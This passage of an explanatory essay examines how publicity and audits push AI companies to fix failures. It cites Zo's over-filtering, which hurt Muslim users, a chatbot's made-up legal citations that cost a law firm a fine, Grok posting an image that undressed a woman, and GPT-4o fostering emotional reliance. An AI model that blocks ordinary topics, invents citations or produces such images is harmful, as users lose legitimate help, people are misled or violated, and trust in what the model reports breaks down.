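Microsoft's Zo avoided the words that had made Tay notorious, but this hurt Muslim users, and outsiders might never have noticed if a journalist had not tested the chatbot.

The filings show a similar bias towards harm that affects the company itself. Companies disclosed the relevant kind of risk for 67% of system failures, such as false answers and security faults, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. Sometimes the customer pays instead. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) describes a case in which a California law firm, not the chatbot's maker, paid a $31,000 fine over a legal filing with citations made up by AI.

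Outsiders' records have the same weakness. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) analyses 962 cases from the AI Incident Database. The database's editors collect cases from the news, so they are likely to miss harms that no journalist hears about.

However, a company can't easily avoid embarrassing screenshots without reducing the underlying fault. It can block one famous request, but it can't predict which of the next billion will go viral, so a general fix may be the easier way to stay out of the news. Sometimes the publicity is also part of the harm. When Grok replied to a woman's post with a picture that undressed her, much of the injury came from the picture's spread, so xAI could not stop the publicity without also reducing the harm.

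OpenAI's work after the GPT-4o scandal is the best evidence that a company can learn more than how to avoid ridicule. By October 2025 it was testing for emotional reliance, which develops in private and rarely attracts public ridicule. But embarrassment was not the only pressure, since the parents of a teenager who had killed himself had sued the company that August.

Publicity seems to work better when it comes with measurements. Allmendinger and colleagues cite an earlier case in which providers of commercial AI systems narrowed accuracy gaps between groups of people after an independent audit published them. A company can't respond to such an audit by blocking one request, because the auditors can run the whole test again.
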